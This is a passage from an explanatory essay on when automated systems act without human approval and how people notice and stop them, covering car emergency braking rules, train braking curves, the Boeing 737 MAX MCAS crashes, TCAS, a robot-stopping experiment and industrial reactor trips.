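| 20% | 50 m | 41 | 36 | 0 |

The earlier finding that the alert alone was significantly worse than both other schemes comes from the 80-metre gap. At 50 metres, waiting 2 seconds helped much less, and after an entirely uneventful trip it was no better than the alert alone.

The alert-only results at 80 metres depend almost entirely on how many drivers never respond. With 10% startling slowdowns, 1,232 drivers had stopped responding by the time of the alert and another 68 panicked. All 1,300 of them crashed, while every driver who braked avoided a collision. The model's assumptions determine how many drivers stop responding, so these results are not an estimate of how often real drivers would crash.

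The second scheme's failure at 50 metres also depends on the exact length of the wait. By a simple calculation from the simulation's settings, a car that waits the full 2 seconds and then brakes automatically needs an initial gap of about 51 metres to avoid a collision, while a car that brakes with the alert needs about 27. The second scheme therefore fell short by about a metre when drivers did nothing, and a slightly shorter wait would have prevented the collisions. But Inagaki and Furukawa point out that cutting the wait to 1 second might make it meaningless, because the driver might not have time to hear the alert, understand it and respond.

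The simulation also covers the possibility that drivers stay more alert when they know that braking is entirely their job. When drivers became less attentive after 20 uneventful slowdowns instead of 10, the alert-only scheme had 19 collisions at 50 metres when 10% of slowdowns were startling, compared with 1,280 for the second scheme with the less vigilant drivers. With the more vigilant drivers, the second scheme had only 4. The alert alone therefore does better only if the prospect of automatic braking makes drivers lose attention considerably faster. This is plausible, but it was an assumption of the simulation and was not tested.

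When the car braked at the same time as the alert, there were no collisions in any condition. Since the simulation has no false alarms and no traffic behind the car, braking immediately could not cause harm. Designers of real cars have to weigh the benefit of braking early against the risk of braking unnecessarily.

### When a car should brake by itself

A driver can avoid an obstacle by braking or by steering, and the last moment to start each is different. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and is closing on a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. Braking has to start at least *v*/(2 × 8) seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle. If the driver can instead swerve 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s², the swerve takes about √(2 × 2/5), or 0.9 seconds, at any speed.

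| Closing speed | Last moment to avoid a crash by braking | Last moment to avoid it by steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

At 30 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver has almost no way to avoid the obstacle and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, the driver can still swerve after it is too late to stop. If the car waits to brake until swerving would no longer work either, it will hit the obstacle at about 70 km/h. Delaying braking until the driver can no longer avoid a crash therefore works well at low speeds, but at high speeds it often only makes the crash less severe.

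UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, allows very little time between warning and braking. When a car is closing on another too fast for the system to avoid a collision, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before the emergency braking. If the system cannot predict the collision that early, the warning can come as the braking starts. The same applies to pedestrians, who can step into the road without notice.

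A warning 0.8 seconds before automatic braking is useful to a driver who is already looking up and about to brake, but it gives most people too little time to decide that the car is wrong and stop it. In practice, the system is therefore much closer to level 6.5 than to level 6.

The regulation requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency can count, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Manufacturers choose the actions, and many cars also accept a firm turn of the steering wheel, which lets the driver swerve without the automatic braking continuing.

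But the car has to infer the driver's intention from the controls. A driver who floors the accelerator may be overriding a false alarm or may have meant to brake. A car that always accepts the accelerator as an override will cancel its automatic braking when the driver has pressed the wrong pedal, while one that never accepts it will leave the driver unable to keep moving if it brakes unnecessarily on a fast road.

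### How much automatic braking helps

Crash data support the idea that adding automatic braking to a warning prevents more crashes. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither, and cars with both did so 50% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. Buyers who chose these features may already have been more careful drivers, but this is less likely to explain the difference between the two systems.

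Automatic braking seems to be slightly more effective in newer cars. A 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a collaboration between car makers and the US road safety regulator, estimated that automatic braking prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. In a later study, Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes in cars that could brake for people on foot, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. Drivers most need the system there because they are also likely to see pedestrians late.

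The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made automatic emergency braking compulsory for new light vehicles in a 2024 rule, FMVSS 127. As adopted, the rule gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. A car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (about 100 km/h).

In the example above, a car can only do this by starting to brake about 1.7 seconds before impact, when the driver could still steer clear. The rule therefore gives up part of the principle of waiting until the driver can no longer avoid the crash. The main US trade group for car makers objected that cars would brake far earlier than drivers expect, which could cause rear-end collisions. It challenged the rule in court in January 2025, putting both the deadline and the no-contact requirement in doubt.

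The trade group had a strong interest in a cheaper rule, but its objection is reasonable. How serious the problem is depends on how often drivers are about to swerve when automatic braking is triggered, and on how well the car can detect this. The car could hold off braking if it detects that the driver is already turning the wheel, but there is no reason to wait if the driver is looking at a phone.

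### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking sometimes stops a car for a shadow, a metal plate in the road or a vehicle in another lane. Regulation 152 requires the system to demand at least 5 m/s² of braking. At that rate, the car loses 18 km/h every second until the driver overrides the system.

Regulators have treated unneeded automatic braking as a safety defect. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the US in 2019 because a programming error could make them brake with nothing in the way. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord in 2022 and upgraded it in 2024, when it covered nearly 3 million vehicles.

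Complaints to a regulator are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most drivers probably never report it. Some reports may also describe correct braking for a hazard the driver did not see. Crash studies record some of the harm, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, but they leave out frights and near misses.

FMVSS 127 tests for two kinds of false activation. In one test the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either test. These tests should catch some obvious errors, but a car can pass them and still brake needlessly at an overpass or a bend.

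False warnings are less dangerous, but they can make drivers worse at the task the system leaves to them. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and slowed their braking. Missing alarms and excessive trust both delayed drivers' recognition of a hazard. An early warning is therefore a low-risk first step only if it is usually right. Otherwise, more drivers will have failed to respond by the time the car has to brake.

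### Braking curves on trains

A train cannot swerve, so its last chance to avoid a collision is always to brake. The track ahead is also fixed and mapped. Together, these facts let designers calculate quite precisely how long a system can leave the driver in charge.

The European Train Control System sends the train its permitted travel distance and a description of the track over that distance. The onboard computer then works backwards from the point where the train must stop. It starts with the emergency brake curve, which gives, for each distance from that point, the highest speed at which the emergency brakes can be relied on to stop the train in time. It then allows time for the brakes to take effect, for the gentler service brakes to stop the train first, and for the driver to act before either.

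Suppose a train is travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h) on level track, and its emergency brakes can be relied on to slow it at 0.8 m/s². It needs 40²/(2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres to stop. Suppose also that the emergency brakes take 3 seconds to build up and the service brakes take 4. If the driver keeps going at 40 m/s, the stages come at these distances from the stopping point:

| Stage | Time before the next stage | Distance from the stopping point |
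|---|---|---|
| The display indicates that braking is needed soon | 9 s | 1,800 m |
| The train reaches the permitted-speed curve, where the driver should be braking | 2 s | 1,440 m |
| A warning sounds | 2 s | 1,360 m |
| The system applies the service brakes | 4 s | 1,280 m |
| The system applies the emergency brakes, if the train is still too fast | 3 s | 1,120 m |
| The emergency brakes reach full force | None | 1,000 m |

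The real calculation also allows for slopes and errors in measured speed, and the service brakes have their own curve, which can make them come on earlier. In the example, the driver has 13 seconds from the first indication to automatic braking, but only 2 seconds from the warning. The warning is a last reminder to a driver who should already be braking, and a driver who relies on it will often be too late.

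A driver who brakes on time stays below the permitted-speed curve and never triggers the automatic brakes. If they come on, the driver cannot cancel them by acknowledging a warning, as drivers can with the British AWS horn. The system can release the service brakes once the train has slowed to the permitted speed, and the driver then resumes control.

The system still causes some nuisance. It has to assume a braking rate that the train can achieve even in poor conditions, and conditions are usually better. If the brakes in the example could slow the train at 1 m/s², it would need only 800 metres to stop, and the system would be making the driver brake 200 metres earlier than necessary. Braking early is safe, but on a busy line it slows trains down and reduces the number that can run.

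Drivers do have a function called "override", but its purpose is to let a train pass the point where its permission to move ends, for example when a signal has failed and the signaller has authorised the driver to continue. The train must normally be stationary before the driver can select override, so the driver and signaller can discuss the decision without a countdown.

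## Noticing and stopping an action already under way

To stop a machine that is already acting, a person has to notice the action, identify the system causing it, judge that it is wrong, find the control that stops it, and undo what it has already done. If a person succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, they will complete all five about 59% of the time.

Automation surprise can keep operators from stopping an action, even when they have an excellent stop button, because they may blame the wrong system. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how this happens, and how a crew can find the right control and still not recover.

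### A system that pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), described in the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft's return to service. When the wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle, known as a high angle of attack, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This pushes the nose down and makes the column feel heavier. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off and the flaps are up.

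Pilots adjust the same stabiliser with switches on the control wheel. They call this trimming, and it means they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces attached to the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot overcome it.

In its original form, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft has two. It gave no alert that it was acting. The pilots could stop or reverse its movement with the trim switches, but when they released the switches, MCAS reset. If the sensor still read high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

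The trim switches only suspended MCAS, although they looked like a way to override it. When the sensor was faulty, using the switches for any length of time made it possible for MCAS to move the stabiliser again. If the pilot had left the switches alone, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only once.

### Three flights with the same kind of fault

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, when a different crew landed it safely. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

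The table is based on the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), in which US accident investigators compared the three flights using preliminary data.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Length of the first MCAS movement | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
| First use of the trim switches | Countered the movement | After the movement ended | About 3 s after the movement ended |
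| Use of the cutout switches | After several movements | None mentioned | After the second movement |
| Result | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The cutout switches, on the stand between the pilots, disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew can then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

The crew of Flight 610 trimmed back after each of the first two movements. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which deactivated MCAS, before retracting them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew trimmed against every movement but did not fully counter the last few.

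A partial correction is dangerous when the machine keeps repeating its action. If, for example, each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot trimmed back 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, the same as if one activation had gone uncorrected.

### Seeing the effect and missing the cause

Both accident crews evidently noticed that something was pushing the nose down, since they trimmed against it, but working out the cause was much harder.

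On all three flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The sensor made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which produced further alerts. To a crew that did not know about MCAS, this could easily look like an instrument problem.

The moving trim wheel was a poor clue to a fault. On both the MAX and the previous 737, another automatic function, the speed trim system, moves the stabiliser during normal manual flight, which also turns the wheel. The pilot therefore has to notice that the wheel is turning too far, for too long or in the wrong direction, while dealing with the other warnings.

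The crews also lacked information that would have helped. The FAA had approved removing references to MCAS from the pilots' manuals and training materials, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* reports that Indonesia's investigators found that the flight manual and crew training did not cover MCAS. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

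Judging whether the action was wrong was also difficult. The usual response to an approaching stall is to lower the nose, so a crew with a stall warning and a low airspeed reading might think the automatic movement was appropriate. The first officer's instruments showed otherwise, but the crew had to decide which instruments to trust.

The NTSB compares this confusion with the Air France 447 accident. French investigators found that the series of messages did not help that crew quickly diagnose the blocked airspeed sensors. The NTSB recommended tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together. Such a tool would probably help, but it would need to identify the alerts' common cause, and a bad sensor could also make its output wrong.

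On the flight that landed safely, the captain tested the cause after several automatic movements by moving the cutout switches to "cutout", then back to normal. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the motor out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This test gave him better evidence of the cause than another alert could have.

But the next crew did not benefit from this discovery. An override on one flight does not protect the next unless someone fixes the fault, and the NTSB's account of what the captain told an engineer after landing lists the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the automatic trimming.

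### Stopping the machine without undoing its work

The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second automatic movement and then apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level.

The flight recorder shows that 32 seconds before impact, the pilots used the electric trim to command two brief nose-up movements. These could only have worked if the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

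The crew had two main controls. The trim switches could restore the stabiliser's position, but using them allowed MCAS to act again. The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric motor that could have restored the position quickly. It was safest to trim the aircraft first and then cut out the motor, though this is much easier to see in hindsight than during a dive.

In principle, the pilots could still turn the trim wheel by hand. The force this takes became a concern after the crashes, and the FAA required Boeing to analyse and test it. Boeing measured how hard suitable pilots could turn a mock-up of the wheels and showed that the system met the requirements up to maximum operating speeds. Those tests don't establish whether the Ethiopian crew could have turned the wheel.

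After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded from the earlier successful flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the failure and deal with it using existing procedures. But the next crew with the same fault had crashed, so only one of the two crews had succeeded. The FAA did issue an emergency directive, four months before the Ethiopian crash, telling crews to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position for the rest of the flight.

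Better flying might have saved either aircraft. The investigation did not blame Boeing alone, as the title of the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) shows. But ThePrint reports that Indonesia's investigators also concluded that "The aircraft design should not have allowed this situation". They seem right to expect more of the design, since it made recovery depend on correctly using two controls that worked against each other.

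### Four seconds on paper

Boeing counted on pilots as a safeguard when it assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation. FAA guidance let it assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column. Boeing put their response time at four seconds, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. According to a revised assessment in 2016, a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic because the pilot could not regain control.

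Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes an official finding that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. A U.S. House hearing record lists a slide on the ten-second figure that cites a Boeing document dated June 2018, four months before the first crash.

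On Flight 610, the crew first used the trim switches after a movement lasting 10 seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used them about 12 seconds after the movement began. These times are two and a half to three times the assumed response time. The comparison is inexact because a pilot would probably respond first by pulling on the column. Both aircraft kept flying after the first movement, so 10 seconds was not always too late to respond.

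A change to MCAS in 2016 made the response time matter more. According to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), Boeing originally assumed that a malfunction would move the stabiliser by at most about 0.6 degrees. Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, a 0.6-degree movement ends after 2.2 seconds, before a pilot who takes four seconds to respond has done anything. With the higher limit of 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reaches the limit in just over nine. Responding in nine seconds rather than four could therefore more than double the movement, whereas the same delay made no difference under the 0.6-degree limit.

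Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, so they left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts. This gave the pilots a much simpler problem to diagnose.

Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, according to an international review that Satcom Guru quotes. It reasoned that the pilot would restore the trim each time, so each new activation would start from a safe position. That holds if every correction is complete, but not every correction on Flight 610 was complete.

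The assumptions affected the design by lowering the hazard's official severity. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", which let it avoid more demanding safety assessments. An override that works in theory but not in practice can therefore make a system less safe, because it lets designers leave out other protection.

### A redesign that needs less from the crew

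The new MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the three flights, the readings differed by roughly 20 or 59 degrees, so this check alone would probably have prevented all of those activations.

The software also limits what happens if MCAS does act by mistake:

- It can act only once each time the measured angle rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches no longer resets it.
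- It can command no more than 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement in total during that event. If the pilots trim against it, it pauses, and afterwards can use only what is left of its allowance.
- It stops if the stabiliser reaches a position beyond which the column might not give the pilots enough control.

Once the angle of attack has fallen, the new MCAS also returns the stabiliser to where it was before MCAS moved it. If the pilots trimmed in the meantime, MCAS returns the stabiliser to the position they chose.

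The FAA now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. To meet this requirement, Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops incorrect stabiliser commands. The change matters more than a better estimate of pilots' response times would have, because the problem no longer grows while a crew takes twelve seconds to respond.

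The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA simulator tests behind the redesign, which measured pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure. This is a serious reason to distrust those tests. It matters less for the redesign than it would have for the original, because the software limits apply however quickly the pilots respond.

Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree leaves the aircraft without the column feel that the regulations require in some unusual manoeuvres. The FAA accepted this after tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the requirements with and without MCAS.

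### Actions that a pilot can see and feel

Other aircraft systems, such as the thrust asymmetry compensation fitted to some twin-engine airliners, act without permission but help the pilot understand what they are doing. If an engine loses power during the take-off run, the other engine tends to swing the aircraft off the runway. The system compares the thrust of the two engines and automatically turns the rudder to keep the aircraft straight.

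As the rudder moves, the system moves the pilots' pedals and the rudder trim indicator with it. The pilots can feel which way the rudder is turning and by how much, and their feet are already on the control they would use to increase or oppose the movement. They don't have to search for the cause, because the engine failure and the swing of the aircraft explain the movement.

Physical movement is not enough by itself. The 737's trim wheel also turned in front of the pilots, and Boeing relied on them to recognise it. The pedals are a better signal because they move in response to an obvious event and in the direction the pilot would probably have chosen. But they might be much more confusing if a faulty engine reading moved them while both engines were working.

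On some newer aircraft, TCAS sends its collision-avoidance advisory to the autopilot, which flies it while the pilots watch and can disconnect the autopilot. With ordinary TCAS, the pilot must disconnect the autopilot, switch off the flight directors (which display steering guidance), and change the aircraft's vertical speed by hand. This is demanding when a collision threatens, because pilots rarely use the technique.

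This could save time. In the earlier example of two aircraft 15 seconds from their closest approach, an autopilot that starts after 1 second opens a vertical gap of about 310 feet, compared with 210 feet for a pilot who starts after 5 seconds. The autopilot also starts when the pilot responds slowly or not at all, which the European radar data suggest is common.

A pilot who sees the other aircraft and knows that the instruction is unnecessary can stop the manoeuvre with little harm. Three seconds after it starts, the aircraft has moved about 36 feet, and levelling off at the same rate adds another 36. But disconnecting can do great harm if the instruction is necessary, so the pilot has to be able to see the reason for the manoeuvre as well as the manoeuvre itself.

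### Stepping in early or late

Even when people understand what a system is doing, they may not know when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied the proposed air traffic system, in which controllers would handle only exceptions. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an incident together on static radar displays, with no time limit.

In the incident, an aircraft reported that it was starting to climb and then lost its radio and altitude reporting. Two streams of traffic were about to cross in the same area. The participants did not know the aircraft's height, where it would go, or whether its collision-avoidance system still worked.

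One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and use more airspace than necessary. Asking every aircraft to announce its plans would overload the controller. A controller who took charge of only the nearest aircraft might direct them towards others that were still choosing their own routes. Even warning the incoming traffic would help little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

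The group did not agree on any of these options. One controller eventually asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

Dekker and Woods identify three linked decisions for an air traffic controller: when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each. An early intervention has to cover many aircraft because it is not yet clear which are in danger, so it is disruptive and hard to justify to pilots who see no problem. A late intervention can concentrate on a few aircraft, but the controller must give detailed instructions in a hurry.

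An automatic alarm does not remove this problem, because somebody has to choose when it sounds. Experience may not help much either. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Controllers may then start to wait longer, until a near miss makes them step in early again.

Dekker and Woods argue that neither training nor experience can remove the dilemma. This claim seems stronger than their evidence allows. The study did not measure how well controllers performed under time pressure, and six people discussing an unfamiliar system may disagree more than a trained team would. Other incidents in the same research series also showed that the three decisions were linked, but the participants were working with a system that did not exist.

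### Waiting for a robot to make its mistake

In one robot experiment, people waited even when stopping the machine took very little effort. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to give a robot simple instructions, such as "put the red bottle onto the white plate", and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot had a moving head with eyes on a screen. In one condition the eyes looked towards an object, and in the other they also showed a mirror image of what the robot was attending to.

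Each participant did three trials with each kind of eyes. In one trial the robot carried out the instruction correctly, in another it picked up the wrong object, and in the third it chose the wrong plate. The experimenters did not tell participants what the eyes were for. The table gives the average time until participants said "stop", measured from the start of the robot's action routine.

| Robot's mistake | Plain eyes | Mirror eyes | Difference |
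|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 0.86 s |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 1.18 s |

The clock started before the robot's mistake was visible, so these are not reaction times. The times for the wrong plate are later mostly because the robot had to pick up the object first.

Mirror eyes made people significantly faster across the two kinds of mistake combined (p < 0.05), but Krüger and colleagues report no separate test for wrong-object mistakes. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, treating the two conditions as separate groups, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the 0.86-second difference in those mistakes, so it could easily be chance. The same people experienced both conditions, so a paired test might find a clearer effect, but only if each person's two times were fairly strongly correlated.

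The combined result is also less reliable than it looks. The degrees of freedom in the published test suggest that the 128 stops were analyzed as independent, although each person could contribute up to four. Someone who is slow to stop one mistake may be slow to stop another, and a test that doesn't account for this can misstate the uncertainty.

Some people benefited much more than the average suggests. When the robot was going to use the wrong plate, the fastest person stopped it after 4.29 seconds if it had mirror eyes, but nobody stopped it before 14.09 seconds if it had plain eyes. The robot looked at the plate well before moving the object there, so an attentive person could predict the error.

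Most participants in the mirror-eyes condition seemed to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate, but waited for its arm to confirm the mistake. Krüger and colleagues suggest that people may have been unsure whether the robot was planning an action or just scanning the scene. That would be a sensible reason to wait, especially as participants had been told not to interrupt correct actions. People might stop the robot sooner with more practice than the experiment's roughly 15 minutes allowed.

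### When waiting becomes a trap

Participants in the robot experiment faced a much weaker form of the controllers' dilemma. They were reluctant to act on early evidence, but they could wait until the arm moved and still stop the robot. With an aircraft or an industrial process, the equivalent confirmation might come too late.

Dekker and Woods describe an earlier example from steelmaking that is closer to the controllers' problem. A 1976 report on Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company, found that supervisors of newly automated plants could not easily see what the process was doing. They were unsure how their intervention would interact with corrections the machine was already making, so they often let problems get worse. This suggests that the difficulty also arises outside air traffic control.

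The 737 MAX crashes fit only part of the pattern. Using the cutout switches early would have disabled the electric trim, but that is minor compared with losing control. The crews' main difficulty was recognising that they should use the switches. By contrast, a pilot watching an autopilot follow a TCAS instruction knows what the autopilot is doing and can interrupt it quickly, so the dilemma is much milder if the pilot can also see the traffic.

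The trap is worst when clear evidence arrives too late for intervention to help. Better information can make the evidence clear earlier. Dekker and Woods recommend that automation show when it is working harder to keep a process under control, rather than sounding an alarm only when it reaches its limit. Such a display could have helped the China Airlines crew whose autopilot was using more and more force to hold the wings level.

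A less disruptive intervention can help too, because people need less evidence to justify it. In one of the air traffic studies, controllers suggested telling pilots which area to avoid because of a possible danger and letting them choose their own routes around it, instead of directing each aircraft.

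## Stop, suspend and reset controls in industrial plants

Operators of chemical plants and power stations also have to choose between stepping in early and waiting for clearer evidence, but plant designers limit how long they can wait. An alarm gives the operator some time to correct a problem. If the problem gets worse, an automatic system shuts the process down without needing the operator's approval and keeps it shut down until somebody deliberately resets the system.

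### A rising pressure

An ordinary control system might keep a chemical reactor vessel at its normal pressure of 10 bar by adjusting the flow of cooling water. If a cooling pump fails, the pressure might start to rise by 0.2 bar a minute. The numbers are invented, but the order of events is typical.

| Pressure | Time since the rise began | What the plant does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
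| 10 bar | 0 min | The control system opens the cooling valve further, without success | Notice the trend, if they happen to be looking |
| 12 bar | 10 min | An alarm sounds | Start the standby pump or reduce the feed |
| 14 bar | 20 min | An automatic shutdown, called a trip, closes the feed valve and keeps it closed | Check that the valve has closed |
| 16 bar | 30 min, if the trip fails | A mechanical relief valve opens | Keep people away |

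The operator has (14 − 12) / 0.2 = 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the standby pump takes 2 minutes to halt the rise, the operator has to start it within 8 minutes of the alarm.

A different fault might raise the pressure by 1 bar a minute. The alarm would then sound only 2 minutes before the trip, and the standby pump would need all of that time. The alarm gives useful warning of a slow fault but almost none of a fast one, so the trip has to work without the operator's help.

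The designer could gain 5 minutes in the slow case by lowering the alarm to 11 bar, but ordinary fluctuations might then set it off. Raising the trip to 15 bar would also gain 5 minutes but make the plant less safe. If the feed valve takes half a minute to stop the rise, a trip at 14 bar keeps the pressure from exceeding 16 bar when it is rising by up to 4 bar a minute, while a trip at 15 bar does so only up to 2 bar a minute.

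The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks for similar margins in reactors. Its draft guide for reviewers, *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), calls for enough room below the trip setting to make needless trips unlikely, and enough above it for the trip to act before the plant reaches its safety limit.

Operators can also misjudge the time they have if they assume a trend will continue in a straight line. In a runaway chemical reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. If the excess over 10 bar doubles every 5 minutes, the pressure is rising at about 0.28 bar a minute when the alarm sounds. At that rate, it would reach the trip setting in 7.2 minutes, but it actually does so in 5 minutes because the rise accelerates.

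### What the operator's response is worth

Process engineers treat the alarm and the trip as separate layers of protection and multiply their probabilities of failure to estimate how often both will fail. They commonly assume that an operator with a clear alarm, a simple task and enough time fails 1 time in 10. If the trip fails 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 1,000.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip share a pressure sensor that has a 0.5% chance of being stuck at a normal reading. The chance that both fail rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%, and most of that risk comes from the shared sensor.

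An operator doesn't always count as a separate layer of protection. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an engineering article on the trade site Control.com, explains that an operator's activity can be the event that starts the danger, an independent layer of protection, or part of the automatic safety function. Someone who opens the wrong valve and then gets an alarm about it may be both the cause of the danger and the supposed protection against it, and the earlier mistake may well affect their diagnosis.

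Much like the 30-minute rule, a US nuclear standard listed by the engineering database GlobalSpec sets response-time criteria for which actions designers can leave to people.

### Why a trip keeps going

After the trip, the pressure in the vessel starts to fall. If the trip reset as soon as the pressure dropped below 14 bar, the feed valve would reopen and the pressure would climb again. The valve could stick in each cycle. With a 1% chance of failure per cycle, ten cycles would give nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure.

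A latch keeps the valve closed after the reading returns to normal. The original MCAS software on the 737 MAX did roughly the opposite, since it could act again because pilots had used the trim switches.

Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603, a US standard for reactor safety systems, also requires a protective action to finish once it has begun, whether a machine or a person started it. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal.

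The rule prevents an action from lapsing when a signal flickers or an operator briefly lets go of a switch, but some actions can still be stopped. In the 1991 edition, the same clause permits operators to intervene deliberately and also permits devices that protect the safety equipment itself.

The standard also separates controlling an action from ending the emergency. It requires an operator to return the system to normal, and Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, describes a dispute over whether this ruled out stopping equipment automatically. The committee clarified that it did not. A pump could therefore stop when a tank is full and start again when the level falls, while the safety system as a whole remained in its emergency state.

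US rules require the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 for applications filed since May 1999, while many older plants can still use its predecessor, IEEE 279. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting the 2018 edition. Its main discussion of the new text is about faults that disable several safety channels at once, not the completion of protective actions.

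NRC reviewers check that an action will finish by looking for "seal-in" circuits, which hold a command after the signal that triggered it has gone. Designers can filter out some false signals before the plant is committed by adding a short delay, or by waiting until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, as long as the system still responds in time. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, an early regulatory guide, recommends that actions started by hand also go to completion.

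There are good reasons to let the protection act first. An operator who stops a needed trip may cause an explosion, while a needless trip usually loses some production. A half-finished action can also be worse than finishing it or never starting it, for example if the feed valve closes but the cooling pumps never start. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, recommend that people generally be able to stop or redirect automation, but accept that some actions must start without human input. Their example is a reactor scram, the rapid shutdown that inserts the control rods.

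### Safe does not always mean stopped

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fission products keep decaying and releasing heat. Just after a scram (an emergency shutdown), this heat is around 6% of full power. For a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, which produced about 2,770 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 170 megawatts, and a couple of hours later it is still close to 30 megawatts. A single button that stopped everything, including the cooling pumps, would therefore be dangerous.

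Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each part of the plant. Under the NRC guidance, the reactor trip should fail in the tripped position, so that losing power to the protection system shuts the reactor down. For many other safety functions, the safe state after a failure is for the equipment to stay as it is, because starting a pump or closing a valve unnecessarily could create a new problem.

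### Three Mile Island

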